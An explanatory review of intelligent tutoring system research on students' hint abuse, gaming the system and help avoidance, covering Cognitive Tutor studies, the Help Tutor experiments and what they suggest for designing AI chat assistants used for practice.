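# What tutoring-system research on hint abuse predicts about students using AI assistants

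## How tutoring software gives hints and how students misuse them

An intelligent tutoring system is a program that marks each step of a student's work and offers hints that its makers wrote in advance. Researchers began building such systems in the late 1960s, for subjects from algebra and physics to the repair of aircraft electronics. The programs log every entry and click, and since about 2000 researchers have used those logs to study how students misuse the help. Some students click through the hints until the software gives them the answer. Others keep guessing until they get it right, and some who are clearly stuck never ask for help.

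Many students now practise with chat assistants such as ChatGPT, which will respond to almost any question. Designers of these assistants have to decide whether to withhold answers, ask questions in return, look for misuse, or tie help to mistakes. Each choice should be judged by how much students know when they work without the assistant. Tutoring-system researchers spent two decades on closely related problems, with simpler software and better records.

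### One step in a tutoring system

In *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, VanLehn describes tutoring programs as two nested loops. The outer loop picks a task, usually a problem that takes a few minutes to an hour. The inner loop runs once for each step, which is an entry that advances the solution, such as a line of algebra or the size of an angle. Clicking the help button does not count as a step.

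Take an invented but typical step from geometry. A triangle ABC has two equal sides, AB and AC, and the angle between them is 40 degrees. The student has to enter the angle at B. She types 140, and the program turns the entry red. (A correct entry would turn green.) She can now try again or ask for a hint. If she asks, she gets the first rung of a hint ladder, a sequence of hints on one step, each more specific than the last:

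1. Look at sides AB and AC. What do their lengths tell you about the angles at B and C?
2. If two sides of a triangle are equal, the angles opposite them are equal.
3. The three angles add up to 180 degrees, so the angles at B and C share 180 − 40 = 140 degrees equally.
4. The angle at B is 140 ÷ 2 = 70 degrees. Enter 70.

The last hint in a sequence, called the bottom-out hint, states the answer to the step. In *Hints*, Goldin, Koedinger and Aleven sorted a geometry tutor's hints into those that point to a feature of the problem, those that state a principle, and bottom-out hints, which show how to get the answer. Moving through the sequence takes very little effort. LearnLab's *Hint sequence* describes a button, such as "Explain more" or "Next", that brings up the next hint, and an "OK" button that returns the student to the problem.

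Tutoring programs differ in whether they wait for the student to ask for help. Andes, a physics tutor, gives a hint only when the student clicks for one. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, which VanLehn called the most widely used system of its day, also gives one automatically after two wrong steps in a row.

The program then updates its estimate of the student's skill. Cognitive Tutors, the family of programs behind much of the research on hints, do this with a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing. In its standard form it looks only at the student's first action on a step and treats a request for a hint like an error. Suppose the program puts the chance that our student knows the rule about equal angles at 0.40. It assumes that a student who knows the rule slips 10% of the time, that a student who does not know it guesses right 20% of the time, and that each step has a 15% chance of teaching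 the rule to someone who lacks it. Her wrong first entry lowers the estimate to

(0.40 × 0.10) ÷ (0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.80) ≈ 0.08,

and the allowance for learning brings it back up to 0.22. A right first entry would have raised it to 0.79.

The outer loop uses these estimates to choose the next problem. Many systems also apply a mastery rule, which lets a student move on only after a set number of correct answers in a row. A program that keeps an estimate can instead move the student on once the estimate passes a threshold, often 0.95. With the numbers above, our student would need three correct first attempts in a row to pass it.

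### The same step in four logs

The table gives four ways in which students might handle this step, with the time in seconds since the step opened.

| Behaviour | Log |
|---|---|
| Hint abuse | 2: hint 1; 3: hint 2; 4: hint 3; 5: hint 4; 12: enters 70, correct |
| Systematic guessing | 3: enters 40, wrong; 5: enters 50, wrong; 7: enters 60, wrong; 9: enters 70, correct |
| Help avoidance | 30: enters 140, wrong; 75: enters 40, wrong; 130: enters 100, wrong; 190: enters 140 again, wrong; opens no hint |
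| Sensible help-seeking | 35: enters 140, wrong; 50: hint 1; 80: hint 2; 125: enters 70, correct |

Hint abuse, or help abuse, means asking for hints quickly and repeatedly to reach the answer without reading or thinking. LearnLab's *Help abuse* describes students who click through hints too fast to read them, stop at the bottom-out hint, study it for a while and then follow it. Gaming the system is a broader term for getting answers accepted by exploiting the software's help and feedback instead of thinking, and it includes both hint abuse and systematic guessing. Help avoidance is the opposite problem, in which students need help but don't ask for it. The algebra tutor limits the harm from help avoidance by automatically giving a hint after two errors.

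LearnLab cites a 2006 study by Vincent Aleven and colleagues in which students using a geometry tutor abused the hints on 36% of their actions, or 14% if a burst of rapid requests counts as one action. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how often students decide to skip the thinking, since the student in the first row of the table made that decision once and clicked four times.

A long run of hints doesn't always mean gaming, either. In logs from 51 ninth-graders, Goldin and colleagues found that students asked for a hint on only 5% of first attempts at a step, but after a first hint, 70% of their next actions were requests for another. When they did try an answer after a hint, they were right about half the time. Nearly all the students asked for further hints in this way, whereas earlier researchers had found harmful gaming in only 8% to 27% of students, so Goldin and colleagues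 concluded that most of these students were trying to learn from the hints. The pace of the clicks is therefore better evidence of gaming than their number, and a gaming detector, a model that labels stretches of logged behaviour as gaming or not, has to use cues of this kind. In 2004 Aleven and colleagues also built a model of when a student should ask for help and when to try alone.

### What the student wants from the help

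Psychologists had terms for different kinds of help-seeking before tutoring software was common in schools. Nelson-Le Gall (1985), in *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning*, distinguished executive help-seeking, in which a student wants someone else to solve the problem for her, from instrumental help-seeking, in which she asks for just enough help to continue alone, such as a hint or an explanation. Earlier researchers had mostly treated asking for help as a sign of dependence or incompetence, and Nelson-Le Gall thought they had overlooked the disadvantages of not asking.

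Nelson-Le Gall wrote that some problems call for executive requests, and that the harm comes from continued reliance on others for more help than the student needs. Students with good instrumental skills also turn help down when they can manage without it. To judge how much help they need, students must know what they don't know, and beginners are often bad at that. She cites an experiment with children aged three to five in which the youngest, who most needed the adult tutor, ignored the tutor most. If the same holds for older students, those who most need help will benefit least from a help button.

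A log records clicks and entries, so a researcher has to infer the student's purpose. The hint abuser in the table appears to be seeking executive help, but that label would be wrong if she read the bottom-out hint carefully and worked backwards to the rule.

### Where the terms come from, and why gaming is not cheating

Baker, one of the field's main researchers, writes in the retrospective *Gaming the System* that Tait, Hartley and Anderson first reported the behaviour in 1973, among students who took lessons by teletype, an electric typewriter connected to a distant computer. A few more reports followed in the 1990s. In 2000 Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger wrote of "hint abuse" and linked it to learning. Some researchers and teachers called the general behaviour "sleazing", a term that came from a high-school student and was too rude for most journals.

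Ryan Baker held a contest to find a better term, and Desney Tan won with "gaming the system". The term appeared in print in 2004 in two articles, one of them a classroom study that linked gaming to learning. The study's title also called gaming "off-task behavior", a description Baker later regretted. A student who games is working on the task, but in a way that lets her avoid the mathematics.

"Cheating" does not describe gaming well, though people easily confuse the two. Education Week (2011), in an article on research into help buttons, wrote that students who learn when and how to ask are more likely to avoid "simply cheating to get answers". Cheating breaks a rule and usually deceives someone about whose work it is. A student who abuses hints uses a button that the designers provided, and the software keeps a full record of it. A student who secretly copies a classmate's homework cheats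 without gaming a system.

The same distinction applies to chat assistants. A student who hands in an assistant's essay as her own, in a course that forbids it, has cheated. But if her teacher gave her the assistant for practice and she asks it for the answer to every exercise, she has broken no rule, though she may learn very little. Enforcing rules more strictly would not help her, but a differently designed assistant might.

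### How a chat assistant differs

A chat assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever it receives. The student writes in her own words and can ask about anything. Nobody has written a fixed sequence of hints for the step she is working on. Unless its designers add them, the assistant also has no stored answer to check her work against and no estimate of her skill.

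Our geometry student could paste the whole problem into an AI assistant and get 70, with the working, in one reply. Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel (2025), in *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming*, note that language models typically give complete explanations, much like bottom-out hints. Hint abuse in a tutoring system shows up as a burst of fast clicks, but a student using an AI assistant needs only one message, so a researcher has to judge its wording. Valle Torre and colleagues classify "Can you just give me the answer to this problem?" as executive, and a question about the difference between two symbols in a programming language as instrumental.

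Free text also has an advantage over the ladder, because a student can explain what confuses her and get a reply to that, whereas the four hints above are the same for everyone. But the reply is less reliable than the bottom-out hint, which a person wrote and could check. A language model composes its answer on the spot and may get it wrong.

Designers can restore some of the limits that the hint ladder placed on help. Under answer withholding, the assistant is instructed not to state the solution. With Socratic prompting, it answers a request for help with a guiding question, such as what the two equal sides imply about the angles. Designers usually write both into the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the student's first message.

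### Practice scores and unaided tests

VanLehn separates steps, which happen on the screen, from learning events, which happen in the student's mind, where no program can observe them. A practice score counts steps, so it measures the student and the software together. An answer copied from the bottom-out hint, which gives the solution, completes the problem as well as one the student worked out. A test taken without the assistant is the better measure of learning because it measures what students can do alone.

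Practice scores and test scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose a student faces 20 practice problems and, on her own, would attempt them all and get 10 right. With answers one click away, she gets 18 right but copies 12 of them, so she thinks through only six problems instead of 20. If she learns mainly by thinking through problems, her test score will fall even though her practice score has nearly doubled. Help can also raise both scores, when a hint lets her understand a problem she could not have solved alone. A teacher cannot tell from the practice score alone which of these has happened.

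In an experiment with a geometry tutor, Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues found that students who practised fewer answers learned at least as much. *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning* describes a version of the tutor that made students name the theorem behind each step. These students spent the same total time as students using the standard version, so they practised only half as many answers. On the test afterwards they did as well as the others on that kind of question, and better at giving reasons and at recognising problems that did not contain enough information to solve.

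Logs alone are also poor evidence of how help affects learning, because students choose how much of it to use. In a class of 18 Dutch high-school students, Valle Torre and colleagues found that those who sent the chatbot more messages had lower midterm exam marks (a correlation of −0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1). Students with less programming experience tended to send more messages, and the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for experience. With so few students, this does not prove that inexperience explains the low marks, but it leaves the chatbot's effect unknown. Goldin and colleagues found the same problem in older studies, where hints sometimes seemed to make performance worse. They argue it is more plausible that students ask for hints when they have not understood.

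A randomized trial deals with this by choosing at random who gets the assistant. The groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a difference in later test scores too large to be chance must come from the assignment. Researchers sometimes randomly assign whole classes or schools instead of single students. Running the trial in real lessons also matters. A colleague told Baker that students in her laboratory stopped gaming when she asked them to, but students in the classrooms he observed typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away.

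Because tests use different scales, researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores spread around the average. If the SD on a test is 15 points, a gain of 3 points is 0.2 SD. A gain of 0.1 SD moves an average student from the 50th to about the 54th percentile.

Many trials report an effect of assignment, which is the average difference between all students who were offered the assistant, including those who never opened it, and all students who were not. If a third of the students with access use it and gain 0.3 SD, and the rest gain nothing, the effect of assignment is 0.1 SD. A school deciding whether to hand out the software needs this figure. Counting only the students who chose to use it would give a larger number, but those students may differ from the others in ways that assigning access by lottery was meant to balance out.

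## Gaming in Cognitive Tutor classrooms and its link to learning

By 2004 several researchers had described students who clicked through hints or guessed their way to an answer, but there was little evidence on how much this mattered compared with ordinary inattention. That year, in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues reported on 70 students aged about 12 to 14 who used a Cognitive Tutor in mathematics lessons on scatterplots, which are graphs that show pairs of values as points. The students came from five classes at two suburban schools in the northeastern United States.

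The day before they started with the tutor, the students watched a narrated slide show on scatterplots. They took a pre-test after the slides, worked with the tutor for two class periods and then took a post-test. On each test they had to choose suitable variables from a set of data and draw the graph, and they earned credit for each correct step. Half the students had one version of the exercise first and half had the other, so that a difference in difficulty would not be mistaken for learning.

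Two of the researchers observed the lessons. Each watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, in an order fixed before class, while appearing to look at someone else, and recorded only the first behaviour they saw. They made 563 observations, about eight per student. They recorded gaming only if the student made several rapid wrong entries or help requests within the 20 seconds, for example by typing 1, 2, 3, 4 in turn.

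| Behaviour | Share of time | Students seen doing it at least once | Correlation with post-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the tutor | 78% | 100% | not reported |
| Talking about the subject | 4% | not reported | −0.24 |
| Talking about something else | 11% | 41% | −0.19 |
| Gaming the system | 3% | 24% | −0.38 |
| Inactivity | 3% | 21% | −0.08 |
| Other solitary activity, such as reading a magazine | 1% | 9% | −0.08 |

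The average score rose from 40% to 71%, so the lesson worked for most students. Students who gamed more scored lower on the post-test, and no other off-task behaviour had a statistically significant link with post-test scores. The correlation weakened only slightly, to −0.34, when the researchers controlled for pre-test scores and end-of-course marks. Gaming predicted post-test scores about as well as pre-test scores did (0.32).

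Chatting took up nearly four times as much of the lesson as gaming, so it should have done the most harm if lost time were the main problem. Baker and colleagues concluded that how students use the software matters more than how long they spend on it. That goes a little beyond their data, because with 70 students the gap between −0.38 for gaming and −0.19 for chatting could easily be chance, and they reported no test of it. The study is good evidence that students who game learn less, but weaker evidence that gaming is worse than chatting.

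Gaming is quick, so a student who spends little of her time on it can still game many steps. If she takes 12 seconds to game a step and a minute to work one out, and she spends 10% of her time gaming, she games more than a third of her steps.

To the researchers' surprise, students who talked more about the subject, to the teacher or to each other, scored lower and gamed more (talking and gaming had a correlation of 0.37). These students may have been getting answers from other people too, which would be executive help-seeking without the software. Or teachers may have gone over to students they saw gaming. The observations can't distinguish between these explanations.

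### The eight frequent gamers

Observers saw 17 of the 70 students gaming at least once. The researchers split these 17 at the median gaming rate, 10% of a student's observations, which left eight frequent gamers. The eight averaged 44% on the post-test, against 78% for the 53 students not seen gaming. But they had also started far behind, averaging 8% on the pre-test against 49%. Low prior knowledge may have led to both their gaming and their low post-test scores.

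To check this, the researchers picked out the 24 non-gamers who had scored 17% or less on the pre-test, 17% being the highest score of any frequent gamer.

| Group | Students | Pre-test | Post-test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent gamers | 8 | 8% | 44% | 36 points |
| Non-gamers with equally low pre-tests | 24 | 7% | 68% | 61 points |

The 24-point post-test gap is large, about 0.7 SD, but very uncertain. If the two groups did not really differ, a gap at least this big would still occur about one time in ten (p = 0.10). The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 5 points in the gamers' favour to 53 points against them.

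The label "frequent gamer" is also unreliable. Three per cent of 563 is about 17 observations, and 17 students gamed, so an observer can have seen most of them gaming only once. One sighting could put a student above or below 10%, depending on how many times the observer checked on her. Errors of this kind usually weaken a correlation, so they are no reason to doubt that a link exists, but they make the figures for these eight students rough.

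Even a much larger sample would not establish the cause. A student who scores 8% on a hard pre-test may have nearly understood the material or may be lost, so the two groups may have differed from the start in ways the test could not detect. Baker and colleagues also offered two explanations. Gaming might be a sign that a student mainly wants to finish, in which case she learns less even on the steps she does not game. Or students might game the steps they find hardest, so that even a little gaming removes the practice they most need. Stopping the gaming would help in the second case, but in the first it might reduce the recorded gaming without improving learning.

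### Harmful and non-harmful gaming

In *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?*, Baker, Roll and colleagues describe an analysis in which a machine-learning program used logged behaviour to separate students who gamed the system and still learned from those who gamed and did not learn. The two groups looked identical to classroom observers.

The harmful kind of gaming tended to occur on the hardest steps of a problem. The detector from this work checks for fast errors and help requests on the same step in one problem after another, especially where the student has never shown that she can do that step. This makes sense because a student loses very little by rushing through a step she has already mastered, but she never practises a difficult step if she rushes past it every time.

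The 2005 study applied the detector to 102 students on the same scatterplot lesson. Harmful gaming was associated with lower post-test scores after controlling for pre-test scores, while non-harmful gaming showed no significant association. The paper reports the first correlation as −0.33, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about −0.23. Some of the correlation may also result from how the detector was trained, because the researchers had used students' test scores to teach it to find gamers who did badly.

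Baker and his colleagues later used the detector to compare how gaming and off-task behaviour harm learning. Gaming tended to reduce what students learned on the step itself, while off-task behaviour tended to reduce their opportunities to practise. In the geometry example, which uses invented numbers, each step had a 15% chance of teaching the rule to a student who lacked it. After ten steps without gaming, she has an 80% chance of having learned it. If she chats and completes only nine, her chance is 77%. If she games four of the ten and learns nothing from those, it falls to 62%, although the software still records ten completed steps, just as it would if she had gamed none.

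### State tests, and studies that found weaker links

The largest of the later samples comes from MATHia, the current version of the Cognitive Tutor. *Math Content Readability, Student Reading Ability, and Behavior Associated with Gaming*, by Khanna, Mathieu and colleagues at the company that makes MATHia, covers 3,361 middle-school students in a Massachusetts district during the 2023–24 school year. The researchers ran a gaming detector on short clips of each student's work. Among students with the same predicted reading ability, those whose gaming rate was one SD higher scored 0.37 SD lower on the state mathematics test. Gaming and reading ability together explained 38% of the variation in scores.

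That is a strong link with a test the software company did not write. But the analysis did not control for earlier mathematics scores, and weaker students game more, so some of the 0.37 must reflect what students knew before the year began.

The evidence from other samples is weaker. In *Looking for Sources of Error in Predicting Student's Knowledge*, Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger used ASSISTments, a program that gives students questions from past state tests and breaks a question into smaller ones after a mistake. They tried to predict 68 students' state test scores from their work in the program, and the predictions were on average 9 points too low on a 54-point scale. They suspected that gaming had made some students look weaker than they were. None of their eight measures of gaming-like behaviour explained the errors to a statistically significant degree, and four were related to the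 errors in the opposite direction from the one expected. However, the students had used the program for only 40 minutes on average, and nobody had watched them for gaming. The study also tested whether gaming hides what students know, not whether it stops them learning.

In *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection*, Huang, Dang and colleagues ran an established detector on the logs of 129 students who used an algebra tutor. They found almost no correlation between gaming and learning gains (−0.02). In one of the two versions of the tutor, students who gamed more even scored higher on the post-test.

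Stronger students appeared to game more because of the order of the tasks. Students gamed most on questions with drop-down menus, where guessing is easy. In that version of the tutor, these questions came in the later units, and stronger students reached more of those units. Huang and colleagues then built a measure that gives more weight to gaming where few other students game. On three datasets, it tracked learning better than the original detector did. A raw count of gaming can therefore be badly misleading when students work on different tasks.

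The closest thing to causal evidence is an experiment with Decimal Point, an educational maths game, which both Khanna and colleagues and Huang's team cite. Students who used it learned more and gamed the system less, and the drop in gaming statistically accounted for the whole gain in learning. In three later studies of a learning game, Baker and colleagues found that boys gamed more, girls tended to learn more, and the difference in gaming helped account for the difference in learning. The 2004 study had found no sex difference in gaming. These analyses assume that nothing else affected both gaming and learning, which is hard to check because researchers can randomly assign students to a learning game but can't assign how much they game the system.

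### Why students game

At first, researchers most often proposed that students gamed the tutor because they had performance goals, meaning that they wanted to do well or look good more than to learn. Earlier classroom research had found such goals among students who asked the teacher for help before trying a problem.

The 2005 study tested this with a questionnaire. One question asked students whether they would most like problems that were easy, problems that would make them look smart, or problems they would learn a lot from "even if I won't look so smart". Neither the answers to such questions nor anxiety correlated with harmful gaming. Students with performance goals worked a little more slowly than the others, with a median of 4.9 seconds per response against 4.4, and made fewer errors. They completed about as many steps as the others and learned about as much. Students who gamed in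 the harmful way liked computers and the tutor slightly less, with correlations of about −0.2.

Baker, Walonoski and colleagues ran a broader test in *Why Students Engage in “Gaming the System” Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (2008), which listed 13 possible reasons for gaming. They compared students' questionnaire answers with their gaming rates in three groups: the 102 students from 2005, another 108 who used a Cognitive Tutor, and 323 who used ASSISTments for a full school year. They also asked 18 teachers to name their top three reasons. The table gives six of the 13 reasons.

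| Possible reason | Teachers who put it in their top three | Evidence from students |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 12 | Gamers more often found the questions frustratingly hard (0.23) |
| Lack of self-drive | 11 | Gamers less often said they finish what they begin (−0.26), but results in ASSISTments were mixed |
| Performance goals | 9 | No clear link in either program |
| Dislike of mathematics | 4 | Gamers liked mathematics class less (−0.21 in ASSISTments) |
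| Anxiety | 4 | No link |
| Dislike of the software | 0 | A weak link in the Cognitive Tutor (−0.19 at most), none in ASSISTments |

The teachers were right about frustration and partly right about self-drive. They were wrong about performance goals, as the researchers had been. They may also have been reluctant to blame ASSISTments because one of its creators, whom they knew personally, ran the survey.

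All of these links are small. A correlation of 0.23 means that frustration explains about 5% of the variation in gaming. The researchers also tested around 40 questions, so a couple would have passed the usual threshold by chance, although the results for frustration and for liking mathematics were too strong to dismiss as chance. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the ASSISTments students answered at the end of the year, and a student who has gamed since September may well find the questions hard by June as a result.

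Frustration fits the finding that harmful gamers game on the hardest steps. Boredom fits less well, because in the 2004 study frequent gamers spent about as much time on other off-task behaviour as non-gamers (15% against 14%). The researchers took this as a sign that lack of interest was not the cause. A student can dislike mathematics and still want to get through it, and gaming is a quick way to do that.

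Difficulty with reading is another likely cause of gaming. In the MATHia data, students with lower predicted reading ability gamed more (a correlation of −0.35). Students gamed in 19% of the clips from lessons with a lot of text and 15% of the clips from other lessons. For a student who struggles to read hints, clicking through to the one that contains the answer may be a reasonable way to keep going.

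### Does the lesson or the student matter more?

*How Content and Interface Features Influence Student Choices Within the Learning Spaces*, by Baker, Corbett and colleagues, compared how much of the variation in gaming could be explained by which student was working and how much by which lesson they were using. If gaming is mostly a habit of certain students, they should game in every lesson, but if it is mostly a reaction to poor lessons, it should be concentrated in those lessons regardless of who takes them.

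In a middle-school tutor, knowing which of 35 lessons a student was using explained 55% of the variation. Knowing which of 240 students it was explained 16%. In an algebra tutor the two tied at 18%, but the lesson still came out as the better predictor, because it needed only 21 separate values to fit the data and the student needed 58. (A model with more values to adjust will fit any data better, so a tie favours the smaller one.)

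The team then looked for what the heavily gamed lessons had in common. They described about 20 algebra lessons by 79 features, such as the reading level of the hints and the number of steps in a problem, and used a detector to label some 1.2 million student actions. One group of related features explained 29% of the differences in gaming between lessons. Students gamed more where the toolbar icons were unclear, where the same number stood for two different things, and where hints stated abstract principles or did not help on later steps. They gamed less where problems included some text that was not strictly mathematical. Adding two more features, whether the starting point was clear and whether the lesson was an equation solver, raised the share explained to 56%. But with 79 features and only about 20 lessons, some features would match the gaming rates by chance, so they are better read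 as possible causes.

One suspected factor in gaming is relevant to withholding answers. Lessons where the last hint more often told students what to do had somewhat more gaming, but the link was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

Another team's study, *An analysis of gaming behaviors in an intelligent tutoring system* (2010), reached the opposite conclusion after examining six college classes that used the physics tutor Andes for homework and test preparation. The student was a better predictor of gaming than the problem, and students also differed in where and how they gamed. This surprised the researchers, who then checked it against logs from high-school students using the Algebra Cognitive Tutor and got the same result.

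The two results conflict less than they seem to. The first team compared whole lessons, which differ in topic, layout and hint quality. The second compared single problems, and problems in the same program share much of their design. The share that each factor explains also depends on how varied the sample is. If the lessons are all similar, lesson quality can't explain much of the difference in gaming, even if students react strongly to a bad lesson. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study consistent with this, in which simple averages of gaming were linked to only one measure of students' motivation, but estimates that adjusted for the curriculum section were linked to several. Students seem to differ in their tendency to game, and the lesson affects how often they act on it.

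If the lesson causes gaming, designers can fix it by rewriting unclear hints, labelling the icons and adjusting the difficulty. Every student benefits, and no one has to identify the gamers. The 2008 study also suggested shorter problems and letting students skip a step and come back to it. If the cause lies with the student, better lessons will not be enough, and the software has to detect who is gaming and respond to that student.

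By 2004 some designers had removed the bottom-out hint or added a delay between hints, but there was no conclusive evidence that either change helped. Baker and colleagues warned that such changes could start an arms race with gamers and hinder other students, including weak students who use hints well. Even with a mastery rule, a patient gamer can finish a lesson without learning it, because the tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and because teachers sometimes move a slow student on so that she does not fall too far behind.

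Carnegie Learning, the maker of MATHia, tested the lesson-side remedy by rewriting the problems in a Grade 7 lesson in clearer language and randomly giving students either the old or the new text; 8,036 students completed the lesson. Weaker readers who got the new text mastered the material at a 13% higher rate and in 30% less time. Khanna and colleagues later reanalyzed the data and found that gaming had fallen only among the stronger readers, whose gains were much smaller, so the clearer text must have helped the weaker readers in some other way. The gains in mastery and time come from the software's own records, though, and the students took no unaided test on the lesson.

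## The geometry tutor that taught students how to ask for help

A hint button is useful only if students can tell when they need it. Aleven and Koedinger's *Limitations of Student Control* (2000) examined whether they can, using logs from a Cognitive Tutor for high-school geometry. Students could ask the program for hints on the current step or look up theorems in a glossary. In the version that Koedinger and colleagues describe, the glossary states about 25 theorems in full, with a simple example of each.

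Students rarely opened the glossary. Many waited too long before asking for a hint and then took more help than they needed, usually paying attention only to the most specific hints. Aleven and Koedinger concluded that tutoring systems should teach students how to seek help, the same way they teach geometry. This required exact rules for good help-seeking, which the two published in 2004 with Bruce McLaren and Ido Roll.

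### When to try and when to ask

The model consists of 57 if-then rules, which cover both good and bad uses of help. In outline, a student who follows the good ones does this:

1. She thinks about the step before doing anything.
2. If she knows what to do, she tries the step.
3. If the step looks familiar but she isn't sure how to do it, she looks in the glossary.
4. If the step looks unfamiliar, she asks for a hint.
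5. She reads the hint and decides whether she can now try the step. If she can't, she asks for the next hint.
6. After a wrong entry, she corrects it if she can see the mistake. Otherwise she asks for a hint.

The model uses the tutor's running estimate of a student's skill to infer whether a step looks familiar to her, since no program can observe that. It uses the time between her actions to infer whether she stopped to think or read.

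The four logs for the isosceles triangle illustrate these rules. The student who opened four hints in four seconds broke the first and fifth rules, because she had no time to think about the step or read the hints. The student who made four wrong entries in just over three minutes took plenty of time, but she broke the last rule, because her first error had already lowered the program's estimate of her skill and she probably needed a hint. The sensible student also started with a wrong entry, then spent 30 seconds on the first hint and 45 on the second before she answered. Neither her mistake nor her second hint request broke a rule.

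### How often students broke the rules

The researchers first ran the model on existing logs, so students got no feedback from it. It classed 72% of all actions as unproductive. That figure includes help avoidance and overly hasty entries as well as gaming, so it is wrong to quote it as the rate of gaming, as people sometimes do. In the fuller 2006 paper, help abuse accounted for 36% of actions, and most of that was clicking through hints. *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, by Roll, Aleven and colleagues, puts rapid consecutive hint requests at 30% of actions in the 2006 paper.

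The 36% for help abuse falls to 14% if each burst of rapid requests counts as one action. If the 72% comes from the same logs, we can calculate the rest of the breakdown. Out of every 100 actions, 36 are help abuse. Counting each burst once reduces these to about 10 and the total to about 74.

| | Every click counts | A burst of hint requests counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Help abuse | 36% | 14% |
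| Other unproductive actions, including help avoidance and hasty entries | 36% | about 48% |
| Actions that fit the model | 28% | about 38% |

Help abuse was by far the smaller part of the problem when counted by decisions instead of clicks. Students more often went wrong by trying to answer when they should have asked for help, or by answering too fast. Help avoidance is also easier to miss in a classroom, because a student who keeps entering answers looks busy.

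The 72% figure depends heavily on how strict the model is. A tutor that objected to nearly three in four actions would be unbearable to use, and the researchers took the result as a sign that the model needed adjusting. But the behavior it tracked was relevant to learning, since how students sought help accounted for as much of the variation in their learning gains as their geometry errors did.

### Why students avoid help

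Roll and colleagues list several mistaken beliefs that students may hold, based on the logs. Some students act as if they should guess whenever they don't know an answer, or as if the only goal were to get the correct answer. Others may believe that only weak people ask for help, that a hint always lowers their skill level, or that making an error is better than asking for a hint.

The last two beliefs are partly right in a program that uses standard knowledge tracing. In the first section's invented example, opening with a hint request would lower the estimate of the student's skill to 0.22, just as a wrong guess would, while a lucky guess would raise it to 0.79. A student who wants a high estimate therefore does better to guess first, even if she has no idea of the answer. Once she has made an error, though, asking for a hint doesn't lower the estimate further, because the program counts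 only the first action. Students who still refuse help are wrong about the scoring or have some other reason, such as pride.

### The Help Tutor

The team then built the Help Tutor, a second tutoring program that ran alongside the geometry tutor and checked students' actions against the help-seeking model. When a student departed from the model's rules, the Help Tutor displayed a message recommending a better action, such as slowing down to read a hint the student had skipped. The two programs coordinated their messages so that the student received only the more useful one.

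The researchers deliberately left students free to ignore the advice because they wanted to teach a skill that students would keep. A tutor can support good behaviour without teaching it, by requiring students to explain each step or by blocking bad uses of help, but the researchers expected those benefits to disappear once students moved to other software.

They tested this in two classroom experiments, each comparing the standard geometry tutor with a version that included the Help Tutor. Education Week reports that the students in the group's studies of the help button were in 10th and 11th grade. To prepare, students in the second experiment had a short lesson on help-seeking, with a video of good and bad examples. They also spent about 10% of their time on a separate program in which they judged how well they knew the skills in the next part of the course. The researchers reasoned that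 a student who overestimates her knowledge won't see any reason to ask for help.

The table combines the account by Roll and colleagues with the numbers of students from the 2011 journal article *Improving students’ help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system*.

| | First experiment, 2005 | Second experiment, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 58 | 67 |
| Average time in the study | about 4.5 hours | about 12 hours |
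| Addition to the geometry tutor | Help Tutor | Help Tutor, lesson and self-assessment |
| Use of hints in the tutor | Better | Better |
| Answers to written questions about help-seeking | No better | Better |
| Use of optional hints in a paper test | No better | No better |
| Geometry learned | No difference | No difference |

In the first experiment, the adjusted model classed 17% of actions as errors, down from 72% under the original model. Students who made more of these errors improved less from pre-test to post-test (a correlation of −0.42).

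### What the feedback changed

Students who used the Help Tutor made fewer help-seeking errors, opened the bottom-out hint less often and spent longer reading hints. These improvements became consistently significant only after long use. The second experiment covered two topics, angles and quadrilaterals, a month apart, and the clearest differences appeared after the second topic. Students in that experiment also seemed more likely to ask for a hint instead of making another error, which suggests that the added preparation reduced help avoidance.

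The feedback had much less effect on how carefully students tried to answer. Roll and colleagues suggest that students who were busy with a problem ignored advice until they got stuck. If so, messages about help would reach students who were already asking for it and miss many who were guessing.

The changes lasted for a while. In the month after the second experiment, all the students used the ordinary geometry tutor, with no advice on seeking help. Those who had received the support spent an average of 12 seconds on a hint before asking for another, against 8 seconds for the comparison group. The difference was nearly one standard deviation and statistically significant (p < 0.01). They also stopped at an earlier hint level on average (2.2 against 2.6), although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

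It is less clear how demanding a test this was, because the journal article's abstract describes that month's work as new material, while Roll and colleagues say the students were revising old material for state examinations. The improvement did not carry over to the paper tests, where some questions came with optional hints. Students who had received the support used these hints no better than the others did. In the second experiment, the supported students could choose the right answer to a written question about what to do when the tutor rejects an answer, but this knowledge made no visible difference to how they used hints on the test.

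### Why they learned no more geometry

Neither experiment found a difference in how much geometry the two groups learned, and Roll and colleagues call the scores a "virtual tie" across all three units tested. With about 30 students in each group, a single comparison has a margin of error of roughly half a standard deviation in either direction, or somewhat less after adjusting for pre-test scores. The experiments therefore can't rule out a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, which might well matter to a school. But similar scores on all three units make a large benefit unlikely, even though the feedback clearly changed how students used hints.

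The researchers considered several reasons why better help-seeking had not improved test scores. The model might have been correcting the wrong behaviour, but that would not easily explain why the errors it flagged predicted poor learning. The improvement in help-seeking might have been too small to matter, but then they would have expected at least a slight advantage in the test scores.

They gave more weight to a third possibility, that poor help-seeking and poor learning have a common cause. A student who doesn't care about geometry may rush through hints and also learn little, and persuading her to slow down will not make her care. A common cause could also explain the link between gaming and test scores in the previous section.

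In a 2007 passage quoted in LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle*, the same researchers take this further by applying a finding from economics that people often prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. A correct answer is an immediate reward, while the benefit of reading a hint carefully comes later, if it comes at all. Students may know how to use hints and choose not to. If so, lessons on help-seeking won't do much, because students already have the skill and need a reason to use it.

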